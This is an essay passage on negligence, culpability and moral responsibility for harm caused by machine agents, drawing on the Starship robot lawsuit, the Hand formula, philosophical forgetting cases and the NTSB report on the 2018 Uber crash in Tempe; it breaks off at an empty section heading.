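# Negligence by machine agents: mindless and willful risk-taking, due care, and shares of responsibility

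## What negligence is and what changes when a machine takes the risk

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts in English-speaking countries usually rely on it when they make one person pay for another's accidental injury, and a person can be negligent without noticing the danger. Judges developed the idea for people, but lawyers now have to apply it to harm from machine agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out actions with little human supervision, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot or a language model that operates software.

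Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, was at work on 22 September 2023 when a six-wheeled delivery robot crossed in front of her. She tried to walk behind it. In the lawsuit described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*, she alleges that the robot suddenly reversed, struck her lower leg and knocked her to the ground. According to 404 Media, which obtained the police report, the robot began to drive away, then reversed towards her again while she was still on the ground. The officer recorded a cut on her arm, and Perez says she also suffered a spinal fracture, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). She is suing the robot's maker, Starship Technologies, and an unnamed remote operator who, she says, either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. No court has yet tested these allegations.

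The accident raises three separate questions: whether the robot's conduct fell short by reversing in a way that a careful driver would not have, who is to blame for that, and who must pay for the injury. The robot may have moved dangerously even though every engineer and operator behind it worked with care, in which case its conduct fell short but nobody is to blame. An insurer may pay although nobody has admitted fault. (Starship offered Perez its insurance details after the accident, 404 Media reports.) Arizona law also separates some of these questions. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* normally treats the company as the robot's operator, but only for judging whether the robot complied with traffic laws. Arizona Revised Statutes' *28-1228. Insurance* (2022) requires the company to carry at least $100,000 of liability cover, which helps to pay a victim and has no bearing on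 blame.

### Duty, breach, causation and injury

A person who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and injury, each as more likely than not. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) reviews these elements with AI companies in mind. Duty is a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and courts now define it so broadly that it seldom becomes an issue. Breach is conduct that falls below the required care. Causation requires both that the injury would not have happened without the careless conduct and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable (proximate cause). Injury means actual harm, typically to body or property, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but can't be sued for negligence.

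Duty and some injury look straightforward for Perez to establish, though she will have to prove the fracture. Causation is harder than it seems because the but-for test applies to the carelessness. She must show that a better sensor or a more alert operator, for example, would have prevented the fall, not just that the robot hit her. A developer might also argue that the machine's unpredictable choice broke the chain of causation between the developer's work and the harm. Choi finds this unpersuasive. Someone who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible, and the exact manner of the injury does not matter as long as its general nature was foreseeable.

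Most disputes are about whether the defendant breached the duty of care. Courts decide this by comparing the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, an imagined figure who takes as much care as people should, which may be more than they usually take. The standard is objective, so it applies equally to a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver, to use Choi's example, and the teenager cannot plead inexperience. If the law judged drivers by their own best efforts, the clumsiest would owe the least care, and pedestrians could not rely on drivers to meet a common standard. For the same reason, an AI developer cannot plead ignorance of a safety technique in common use. Following industry practice is also not enough if the whole industry takes too few precautions. The standard varies with the task and setting, so reasonable care for a self-driving car may be quite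 different from reasonable care for a language model.

Because this standard is objective, a court can ask whether a robot reversed as a careful driver would have, without first deciding whether anything in the robot counts as noticing. The court must still choose what to compare the robot with. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) asks whether a "reasonable algorithm" should replace the reasonable person, and leaves the question open. He reports the legal scholar Ryan Abbott's argument that if one standard covers both human drivers and self-driving cars, then as the cars improve, people will in effect be liable even for accidents that a careful human could not have avoided. Ashton grants that the benefit on the roads would be fewer deaths, but he has reservations about fields such as exchange trading, where holding people to a machine's standard might eliminate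 jobs without any such benefit.

Arizona's statute requires a human who "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control". This is weaker than the requirement FOX 10 Phoenix describes, which is for an agent who actively monitors the robot. A remote operator who was watching a different robot at the time might have complied with the statute and still have failed to take reasonable care.

### The Hand formula

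The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough comes from a shipping case. In January 1944 two men from a tug readjusted the lines that held a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. The lines gave way soon afterwards and six barges drifted off. One of them, the Anna C, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was aboard to see the leak, and it sank. Part of the dispute was whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended.

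The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A precaution is required when

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula and reasoned by comparison instead. P rises when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and B includes more than wages, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

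To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that a rear sensor costs $40 per robot per year. Without it, each robot has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of backing into someone and causing a serious injury, and such an injury costs $200,000. P × L is then $100 per year. If the sensor would prevent every such accident, reasonable care requires it, because it costs less than $100. If it would prevent only 30 percent of them, it saves $30 a year, which is less than it costs, so the company may leave it out. The company would still have to consider other precautions, such as a slower reversing speed.

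P must be the probability that a reasonable agent would have estimated beforehand. It is not 1 just because the accident happened, and it is not whatever figure the defendant had in mind. Suppose the company's own software put the chance at 1 in 20,000. P × L would then be $10, and skipping the sensor would look sensible. But if the company had a log of near misses that pointed to 1 in 2,000, and any careful company would have read it, then the company was negligent, because its estimate was careless even though its arithmetic was right. Hand likewise asked what was within "reasonable expectation" in a busy wartime harbour, and found that hurried crews might well handle the lines badly. The point matters especially for machines, because many of them choose their actions using their own risk estimates. Ashton notes that an algorithm with a wrong estimate of likelihood could escape a finding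 that it intended a harm. An objective P prevents a similar escape from negligence, since a machine that underestimates a danger still owes the same care.

Machines also change the scale of risk-taking. Ashton points out that when a system repeats an action many times, the chance of at least one bad outcome can become large even if the chance each time is tiny. With 1,000 of the robots in the example, the chance of at least one serious injury within a year is about 39 percent. The comparison between B and P × L stays the same, because the cost of the sensors also grows with the fleet, but it becomes less believable for the company to say that it thought the risk too remote to consider.

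### From negligence to purpose

The Hand formula sorts reasonable risks from unreasonable ones without considering what the risk-taker was thinking, whereas criminal law does consider it. Section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have adapted, distinguishes four levels of culpability. The table applies them to a person who reverses a delivery robot by remote control and injures someone.

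| Level | State of mind | The remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but is not | Never thinks to check the rear camera |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards such a risk | Sees people walking behind the robot and reverses, hoping that they will move |
| Knowledge | Is aware that the harm is practically certain | Sees someone lying against the rear wheels and reverses to save time |
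| Purpose | Has the harm as a conscious object | Reverses in order to hurt the person |

Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person is aware of the risk. Someone who acts knowingly considers the harm more probable than a reckless person does, and someone who acts purposely aims to cause it. Proof of a higher level always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Because the Code is written for crimes, even negligence requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, whereas any failure of reasonable care is enough in an ordinary civil suit. The terms also vary between countries, as Ashton warns, although the United Kingdom now also requires awareness of a risk for recklessness.

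Willful blindness, which means avoiding evidence that would confirm a suspected risk, should be grouped with knowledge. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine in a 2011 patent case, Global-Tech v. SEB. According to the National Law Review's summary, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, which is more than negligence or recklessness requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) explains that proof of both can substitute for proof of actual knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, awareness that a fact is highly probable is enough to count as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes the opposite. If a company's engineers strongly suspect a fault in the reversing software, and its managers share the suspicion but cancel the test that would confirm it,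 the law could treat those managers as knowing about the fault. Knowing about the fault would still not amount to knowing that someone will get hurt, which requires practical certainty under the Code's definition.

Two terms for machine agents follow from this ladder. Mindless risk-taking, which lawyers call inadvertent, is creating an unreasonable risk without registering it, and corresponds to negligence in the table. "Mindless" describes the act and does not imply that the agent has no mind. Willful risk-taking, which lawyers call advertent, is registering an unreasonable risk and going ahead, with or without a wish to cause harm. It covers recklessness and the more culpable levels. For a machine, registering a risk would mean at least that the information it uses to select its action includes the danger. A robot that never detected Perez took the risk mindlessly. One that detected a person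 behind it, but reversed because its software gave more weight to a delivery time, took the risk willfully.

Taking a known risk is a fault only if the risk is unreasonable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a recklessness provision modelled on the Code, gives the example of a surgeon, who may create even a substantial risk for a proper purpose. A self-driving car that registers a small chance of collision at every junction and drives on is in much the same position.

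The phrase "willful negligence" does not match any of the Model Penal Code's levels of culpability. Lawyers use it loosely, often to mean recklessness, but "willful" implies awareness and negligence doesn't require it. Under the Code, a person who acts knowingly also acts "wilfully", and knowledge is two levels above negligence.

### Dividing responsibility

An agent is causally responsible for a harm if its conduct helped cause the harm, as the robot's reversing did if Perez's account is right. An agent is morally responsible if it deserves blame for the harm, and philosophers dispute whether someone who never noticed the risk can deserve blame. A party is legally responsible if the law makes it answer for the harm, usually by paying money.

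Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for a harm among the parties by percentage, and the victim's own share generally reduces what she can recover. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole award from any one responsible party, who must then seek the others' shares from them. If the Serbian newspaper report, Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*, is correct, Starship's lawyers argue that Perez contributed to her own injuries. The court would probably assign her a percentage of the responsibility if they succeeded.

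Hand's barge case contains early rules similar to both of these. The attendant's absence had let the Anna C sink, so her owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug each bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not weigh whose carelessness was worse. The absence had nothing to do with the collision itself, so the barge's owner could collect all of the collision damage from the charterer. The charterer could then reclaim half from the tug's owner, whose liability the law limited to a fund. If the fund ran short, the charterer bore the shortfall rather than the barge's owner.

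### What a machine changes

The ladder depends on what the risk-taker was aware of, and people dispute whether machines are aware of anything. With human defendants, juries infer awareness from words and conduct. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside. He argues that we can look inside an algorithm, because anyone with access can observe what it predicted. This may not hold for every system. Ashton notes that some systems, which learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward, may never explicitly predict an outcome, so there would be no forecast of harm to find. In a large neural network, the relevant numbers are not labelled. Even if an investigator finds a forecast, it remains open whether a stored probability amounts to the conscious disregard that recklessness requires.

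Courts have sometimes avoided the problem by looking at the programmer. In Quoine v B2C2, a 2020 Singapore case that Ashton discusses, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange left one firm's trading algorithm in an empty market. The algorithm traded at a fallback price, set by its programmer nine months earlier, that was about 250 times the going rate. The exchange argued that the trades were void for mistake. Because the algorithms were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, the court asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, and the exchange lost. This reasoning is hard to apply to a system that has learned its behaviour from data, because its programmer may never have considered the action in question.

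A machine also cannot pay compensation, because it owns nothing and has no legal personality, so any money must come from a person, a company or an insurer. Without legal personality, it cannot commit a crime either. An accessory's guilt depends on somebody else's crime, as Ashton explains, so a machine's owner cannot be an accessory to what it does. Owners who deliberately use a machine to do harm are guilty, as they would be with any other tool. But if a machine learned the harmful behaviour and nobody intended it, a court may have no one to convict.

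Another difference is that several parties shape what a machine does. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it tasks. Choi adds the contractors who compile and clean training data, and the third parties who retrain a finished model. If retraining substantially changes the model's behaviour, the original developer has a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable. Perez can pursue a single company that both made and ran the robot. When different firms do these jobs, each can blame the others, and the injured person may have no way to find out whose decision produced the behaviour that hurt her.

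## The careless shipowner and the forgotten dog: when risk-taking is blameworthy

A court can find a remote operator negligent without deciding whether he noticed the danger. Whether he deserves blame is a separate question, which philosophers have studied mainly through short invented cases about people. In one of the oldest, a shipowner suspects a danger and talks himself out of it. In a more recent one, a woman harms a dog she is fond of because she forgets it is there. Many people would blame both, but some philosophers think blaming the woman is a mistake.

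### A shipowner who stifled his doubts

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send an old, poorly built ship to sea full of emigrants. Others have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. The doubts make him unhappy, and he thinks perhaps he should have the ship overhauled, at great expense. Instead he tells himself that it has come home safely many times, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that suspecting builders and contractors is ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

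Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. His sincerity is no excuse, since his evidence did not entitle him to believe the ship was safe. He would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though no one would have found out. Negligence law differs, since passengers who arrive unhurt have no injury to sue for. The Hand formula counts the loss to everyone on board, but insurance covered the owner's own loss, which gave him a private reason to think the overhaul too expensive.

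The shipowner's conduct is close to willful blindness but doesn't quite meet the legal tests. He thought it possible, not highly probable, that the ship was unsound, and by sailing day he sincerely believed it was sound. His conduct looks worse at the earlier stage, when he was aware of a risk to everyone on board and chose to get rid of his doubts rather than call in a shipwright. That was willful risk-taking, even if he no longer saw any danger when the ship left.

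Clifford partly accepts the objection that the owner's wrong was to send the ship out, whatever he believed, since a man who is certain that his ship is sound can still have it examined. But Clifford thinks that someone who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt, so the owner was already doing wrong when he began to convince himself.

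### A dog in a hot van

The second case comes from the philosopher George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes it in full. Alessandra drives to school to collect her children, with the family's border collie in the back. The day is very hot, but the pick-up has never taken long, so she leaves the dog in the van. Inside, she spends several hours sorting out a muddle over misbehaviour and punishment. She forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious from the heat.

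Alessandra has no ill will towards the dog. Sher attributes her lapse to the strain of an unusual situation, but he assumes the strain was not severe enough to excuse her. During those hours she never thinks of the danger and decides to accept it, so her risk-taking is mindless.

Alessandra's lapse is less mindless than it may seem, because she knew when she parked that the dog was in the van and that the day was hot. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak uses the term "true negligence" only for people who are never aware of the risk, or become aware of it too late. Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, accepts that distinction but points out that a forgetful person may hold all the relevant beliefs and still fail to draw the obvious conclusion. Alessandra might have said where her dog was if anyone had asked, but nobody did, and her knowledge had no effect on what she did.

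A case of Husak's "true negligence" comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A workman mending a roof in a busy town throws slates into the street without first looking down. Clarke supposes that it did not occur to the workman that anyone might be below.

### The argument against blame

Under the awareness condition, a person is blameworthy for a wrong only if it can be traced to some awareness of wrongdoing or risk. Michael Zimmerman used a strict version in 1997 to argue that people are rarely to blame for what they do in ignorance, and Gideon Rosen argued similarly in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the reasoning with an example. John presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. The argument goes as follows.

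1. Blame requires control, and the relevant kind of control requires awareness. John did not know that he was starting the treadmill, so he is not directly to blame for doing so.
2. He can still be to blame indirectly, but only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
3. People cannot decide at will what to believe. John is therefore to blame for his ignorance only if it came from something he did control, such as throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread.
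4. That earlier act has to pass the same test. If John did not realise that it was wrong to throw the booklet away, he is to blame for doing so only if he is to blame for that ignorance too, and the search moves back another step.
5. The search can end only at something he did while knowing that it was wrong.

Philosophers call this last kind of act akratic, meaning the person acts against his own judgement of what he ought to do. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act". Zimmerman thinks that ignorant wrongdoing very rarely begins with such an act. Rosen stresses that it is hard to tell whether it did, so we are rarely justified in blaming anyone who acted in ignorance.

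The first step needs the most support, and Zimmerman defends it with a case that Clarke discusses. Sam walks past a department store without going in. The next person to enter will be the store's millionth customer and receive a valuable prize. Sam is able to walk in, so he has what Zimmerman calls standard control over winning. He lacks enhanced control because he does not know about the prize, and it would be unfair of his wife to blame him for missing it. Zimmerman infers that responsibility requires enhanced control.

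The criminal law scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that people have no control over what they are failing to think about, and invite the reader to "try thinking of what you are not thinking of, but should be". They add that everybody overlooks many things at every moment, so overlooking one of them reveals no moral defect. In a 2010 review of Sher's book for the online law journal Jotwell, Ferzan complains that those who want to punish negligence usually want to spare the stupid and the clumsy, but have no fair basis for the distinction. Her argument concerns punishment and has little bearing on compensation, so Alessandra might still owe the vet's bill if the dog had belonged to a neighbour.

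### Where tracing runs out

Philosophers call it tracing when they explain blame for an unaware act by pointing to an earlier, aware one. The usual example is a drunk driver who never sees the pedestrian he hits but knew what he was doing when he started drinking. The shipowner also fits, because he knew of the risk before he persuaded himself that the ship was safe.

Even the shipowner might escape blame under Rosen's strict version, which requires a belief that the act is wrong, all things considered. He thought only that *perhaps* he ought to overhaul the ship. A principle that excuses him because he left that doubt unresolved is hard to accept, and it would encourage others to do the same. Alexander Guerrero's condition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more plausible, and the shipowner meets it. A person who admits that an act might well be wrong can be to blame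 for going ahead, because people morally ought to hold back when others may get hurt.

Alessandra's case is harder for the strict argument. The earlier choice might be leaving the dog in the van, but she expected to be gone for a few minutes, and Sher assumes that this was not wrong. She could have set an alarm on her phone, but nothing suggested that she would need one. Giving her full attention to her children's trouble was not wrong either. Her concern for her children made her more likely to forget the dog, but it is a good trait. None of these is a choice she knew to be wrong when she made it, so a defender of the strict argument has to say that she is not to blame at all.

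Some philosophers try to save tracing by requiring less awareness at the earlier time. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough if the person could have foreseen the general kind of harm, without its details. Manuel Vargas had argued that many apparently easy cases fail the awareness test even at the earlier choice. Timpe replies in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that the difficulty shrinks when we look more closely at what the test requires. He counts beliefs that the person is not consciously thinking about. Nelkin and Rickless, in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* (2017), apply a new version of tracing to forgotten dogs and errands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that such cases usually involve an earlier failure to guard against forgetting, and that awareness of a risk of forgetting is enough, even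 if the person never judged it wrong to take that risk.

This is reasonable to say about Alessandra, since leaving an animal in a hot vehicle for even a few minutes should make a person careful. But Clarke constructs cases in which the earlier conduct seems faultless. In one, he comes home and notices that a tyre is low on air. His wife has a can of sealant in her car but will not be back until late, so he makes a mental note to ask her for it and leaves a written reminder on the dresser. In the morning he overlooks the reminder and drives off. The tyre goes flat, he misses a meeting, and several colleagues have to rearrange their schedules. He took the precautions a sensible person would take, but still thinks he is slightly to blame. Tracing cannot explain that blame, so its defenders have to reject the verdict, which Clarke concedes is open to dispute.

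### Capacities that a person fails to use

Hart replies that control does not require awareness at the time. He asks first whether the person failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and then whether this person, given his own mental and physical capacities, could have taken them. For the roof workman, the answer to both questions is yes. He was fully able to look down, and if he had, he would have seen the people in the street. Clarke answers Alexander and Ferzan's challenge in a similar way, arguing that a person can try to think of what she is not thinking of by asking herself whether she has forgotten anything.

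The reply is less secure for Alessandra, because she had to remember something and remembering is not an action. Sher says she could have remembered in the sense that she would have done so in an appropriate range of similar situations. Neil Levy objects that whether she could have remembered then depends on which situations we include. She almost always remembers the dog on ordinary school runs, but may hardly ever remember it on afternoons as fraught as this one. Some philosophers look at her past record instead, but that is an imperfect guide, because a person may have a good memory and rarely use it for things she doesn't care about, or may have lost an ability she used to have.

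In *Responsibility and the Negligence Standard* (2010), Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, argued that we are responsible for failures within what he called the domain of secure competence, even when we did not intend or notice them. This domain covers the things a person can count on doing successfully if she sets out to do them. To disown a failure within it would be to admit that we are not really competent there. This fits the workman, and it explains why someone who drops a cup usually apologises instead of saying that her hand malfunctioned. Keeping track of a dog during a short errand is also within most owners' secure competence. It is less clear that keeping track of it through hours of conflict is, so Raz's account faces the same difficulty about the range of situations. Raz was also writing about responsibility, and a person may be responsible for a lapse without deserving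 much blame for it.

### Lapses below one's own standard

Clarke proposes a standard for remembering that is neither an obligation nor a mere ideal. In his main example, he promises his wife that he will buy milk on the way home, but he starts thinking about a paper he is writing, drives past the shop and arrives without the milk. He did nothing wrong earlier, since he does not often forget his plans and setting an alarm would have been excessive. But he can remember such things, he nearly always does, and no car crash or shocking news distracted him. His forgetting therefore fell below a standard that applies to him, given his abilities and his situation.

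Clarke claims that a person is to blame for an omission she is unaware of if three conditions hold. First, she has the ordinary adult capacities to deliberate, decide and respond to moral reasons. Second, she is free in failing to act, meaning roughly that she has the ability and opportunity to act and nothing like a stroke prevents her. Third, her lack of awareness falls below the standard for someone with her abilities in her situation. These conditions are sufficient, so a person may be to blame without meeting all three.

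The proposal accounts for the millionth customer better than Zimmerman's own principle does. In the original story, Sam's ignorance is not substandard, because he had no way of knowing about the prize. In Clarke's version, Sam has read in the newspaper that morning that the store will give a prize to its millionth customer, and that a dummy in the window will raise its hand when the next customer is due to win. He forgets the article and walks past the raised hand. His wife now has some grounds for complaint, although he is no more aware of the prize than in the original. Zimmerman's principle treats the two versions alike, whereas Clarke's explains why they seem different.

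Rosen also argues from fairness. He says we cannot reasonably expect someone to refrain from an act he blamelessly thinks is permitted, and it is unfair to sanction him when we could not have expected anything else. Clarke answers that "expect" has two meanings. If it means "predict", Rosen's first claim is true but irrelevant, because we may blame someone for a wrong we predicted. If it means "hold to a rule", the claim is doubtful, because an obligation does not lapse when someone blamelessly fails to recognise it.

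Sher goes further and holds a person responsible for an unwitting wrong if she should and could have known better, and if her own attitudes, dispositions and traits caused her to miss it. Alessandra forgot the dog partly because she is devoted to her children and anxious about conflict, and the lapse is hers because these traits are part of who she is. Sher rejects what he calls the searchlight view, on which we are responsible only for what we are conscious of when we act. As Ferzan explains in Jotwell, he thinks this view seems right only because it is framed from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do, whereas we judge responsibility from outside and afterwards.

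This explains why we attribute the lapse to Alessandra, but not why she deserves blame for it. Levy accepts that the act must originate in the agent, but denies that this is enough for responsibility. Angela Smith argues that a lapse is blameworthy only if it has a rational connection to what the person values, as when forgetting a friend's birthday shows that the friend does not matter much to them. Alessandra's forgetting does not show that her dog matters little to her. The shipowner fares worse on Smith's test because, although he wished the emigrants well, he was not willing to pay for their safety.

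Clarke's account avoids some of this trouble because it depends on what Alessandra was able to do, not on what her traits happened to cause. Levy objects that Alessandra does not control whether her memory works on a given occasion, so its failure is a matter of chance, and it is unreasonable to demand good luck. This objection has some force against heavy blame or punishment, but less against the mild blame that Clarke thinks his wife may feel about the milk.

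Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people see a bad outcome, wrongly infer that the forgetful person did not care, and blame her for that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Murray and colleagues (2019) found evidence against this. In forgetting cases, ordinary people assigned responsibility mainly by whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, not by how much concern she had shown. This is close to what Hart and Clarke would predict, but it cannot settle whether assigning responsibility this way is fair.

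### When someone else designed the capacities

Engineers' decisions largely determine what a delivery robot detects and overlooks, whereas nobody designed Alessandra's memory. This difference changes what each view implies.

On the strict awareness argument, a person's blame goes back to an earlier choice of her own. A robot that never detected the pedestrian behind it made no such choice, but its developer may have made one. If an engineer knew that the rear sensor missed people on the ground and released the robot anyway, she is to blame for releasing it, and none of her blame comes from the robot, which had none. If nobody at the company considered the problem, then on this argument they are blameless, as Alessandra is, and there may be no one to blame. The company could still have been negligent and have to pay compensation.

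Hart's second question, whether this agent could have taken the precaution, is easier to investigate when the agent is a robot. A robot with no rear sensor could not have noticed the pedestrian, so we should ask about the people who left the sensor out. If the robot has a sensor, engineers can simulate the same scene thousands of times with small changes and count how often it detects the person, which nobody can do with Alessandra's afternoon. They still have to decide which changes to include, so Levy's objection about the range still applies. Raz's domain of secure competence would correspond roughly to the conditions in which the developer claims the robot works reliably, and a failure inside those conditions counts against the developer's claim.

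Clarke's standard adjusts to the abilities of the individual. This seems fair for people, who did not choose their abilities, but it is awkward for designed agents, because a developer could lower the standard for a robot by building a less capable one. The objective standard in negligence law prevents this. Clarke's conditions also require a capacity to respond to moral reasons, so a robot without that capacity is not blameworthy for performing below its own usual standard.

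Sher's view is the most open to blaming a machine, because he does not require that an agent chose or controlled the traits that caused its lapse. A robot would not automatically be excused just because engineers selected its dispositions. But Sher counts such traits toward blame because they help make someone a responsible agent. He would first need a reason to regard the robot as a responsible agent, and the causes of a particular accident cannot provide one.

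### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose to judge what machines do without settling whether they have minds. They call this "mind-less morality" and extend it to animals and organisations. They start from a level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features someone chooses to describe a system. At a given level, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Morality is a threshold on the observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

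Suppose we describe a delivery robot by its position, its speed and its distance from the nearest person, and set the threshold so that it must never move towards someone less than a metre away. The robot stops when a pedestrian steps out, sets off again unprompted, and learns to give way sooner at busy corners. At this level of description it is an agent, and it violates the threshold if it reverses into somebody. An engineer who describes the same robot by its source code may find only fixed instructions, including those for learning. At that level the robot is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

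The proposal helps decide whether a machine's conduct fell short. Floridi and Sanders separate that question from responsibility, so a machine can be answerable as the source of a harm, and people can repair it or take it out of service, without having to show that it deserves blame. But their rule is harsher than negligence. A robot that drives with perfect care still violates the one-metre threshold if a person suddenly stumbles into its path, and a single violation makes it evil under their rule. The threshold could apply to precautions instead of distances, but someone would then have to say which precautions are reasonable, and courts already use the reasonable-person standard to decide that.

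Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, objects to calling such a machine a moral agent. He argues that accountability is central to the meaning of the term, and that we can sensibly hold only conscious beings accountable. Praise and punishment are rational responses to someone who can feel pride or shame, but it seems irrational to censure a thing that feels nothing, however sophisticated its computations. Floridi and Sanders could reply that repairing a robot or switching it off does not depend on its feelings. They would be right, but we also repair and switch off faulty heaters without calling them evil. The threshold can still serve as a test of conduct. The objection does count against the words "moral agent" and "evil", because they imply that repairing a machine holds it accountable.

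Those words could also draw attention away from the designers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) examines whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does, a question Floridi and Sanders had not explored in depth. The cases about people suggest that the agent's unpredictability alone would not relieve the designer of responsibility. A designer who releases a system that can rewrite its own rules usually knows that she cannot foresee everything it will do. She is aware of a risk, as the shipowner was before he persuaded himself that his ship was safe, and whether she is to blame depends on how large the risk was and what she did about it.

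## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a machine that did not register the risk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. At the wheel was an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

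The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her continuously from then on, mostly by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The table is based on the NTSB's timeline.

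| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
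| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room to steer around it; a one-second delay before braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
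| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a typical goal for objects of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of following the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road from left to right, which a few consecutive positions would have shown. The software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history that was either standing still or moving up the road with the traffic. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would enter the car's path.

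The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real. It did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the same limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

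The car was doing 43 mph when the delay began and 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. It was already slowing, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Vasquez did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Removing the delay would probably not have saved Herzberg. The design limited how quickly braking could build up, so by a rough calculation, braking at once as hard as the design allowed would have cut the impact speed only to 30 to 35 mph. The car needed to predict her path several seconds earlier.

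### A road without jaywalkers

The system did not register the risk partly because, in the NTSB's words, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could assign a vehicle the goal of following its lane, but it had no goal of crossing the road for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. The missing goal and the discarded movement history therefore worsened each other's effects.

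Arizona law required Herzberg to give way to cars where she crossed, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. But a company that tests cars in a city has to expect people to break this rule. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber also trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians, some of which crossed away from a crosswalk. The company had therefore foreseen the hazard and prepared its operators for it, but had not programmed the software to account for it.

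The car did not drive as well as a careful driver would have. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. On a later night, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which allowed for jaywalkers and kept an object's history when its classification changed. In the simulation, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

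### What the car registered

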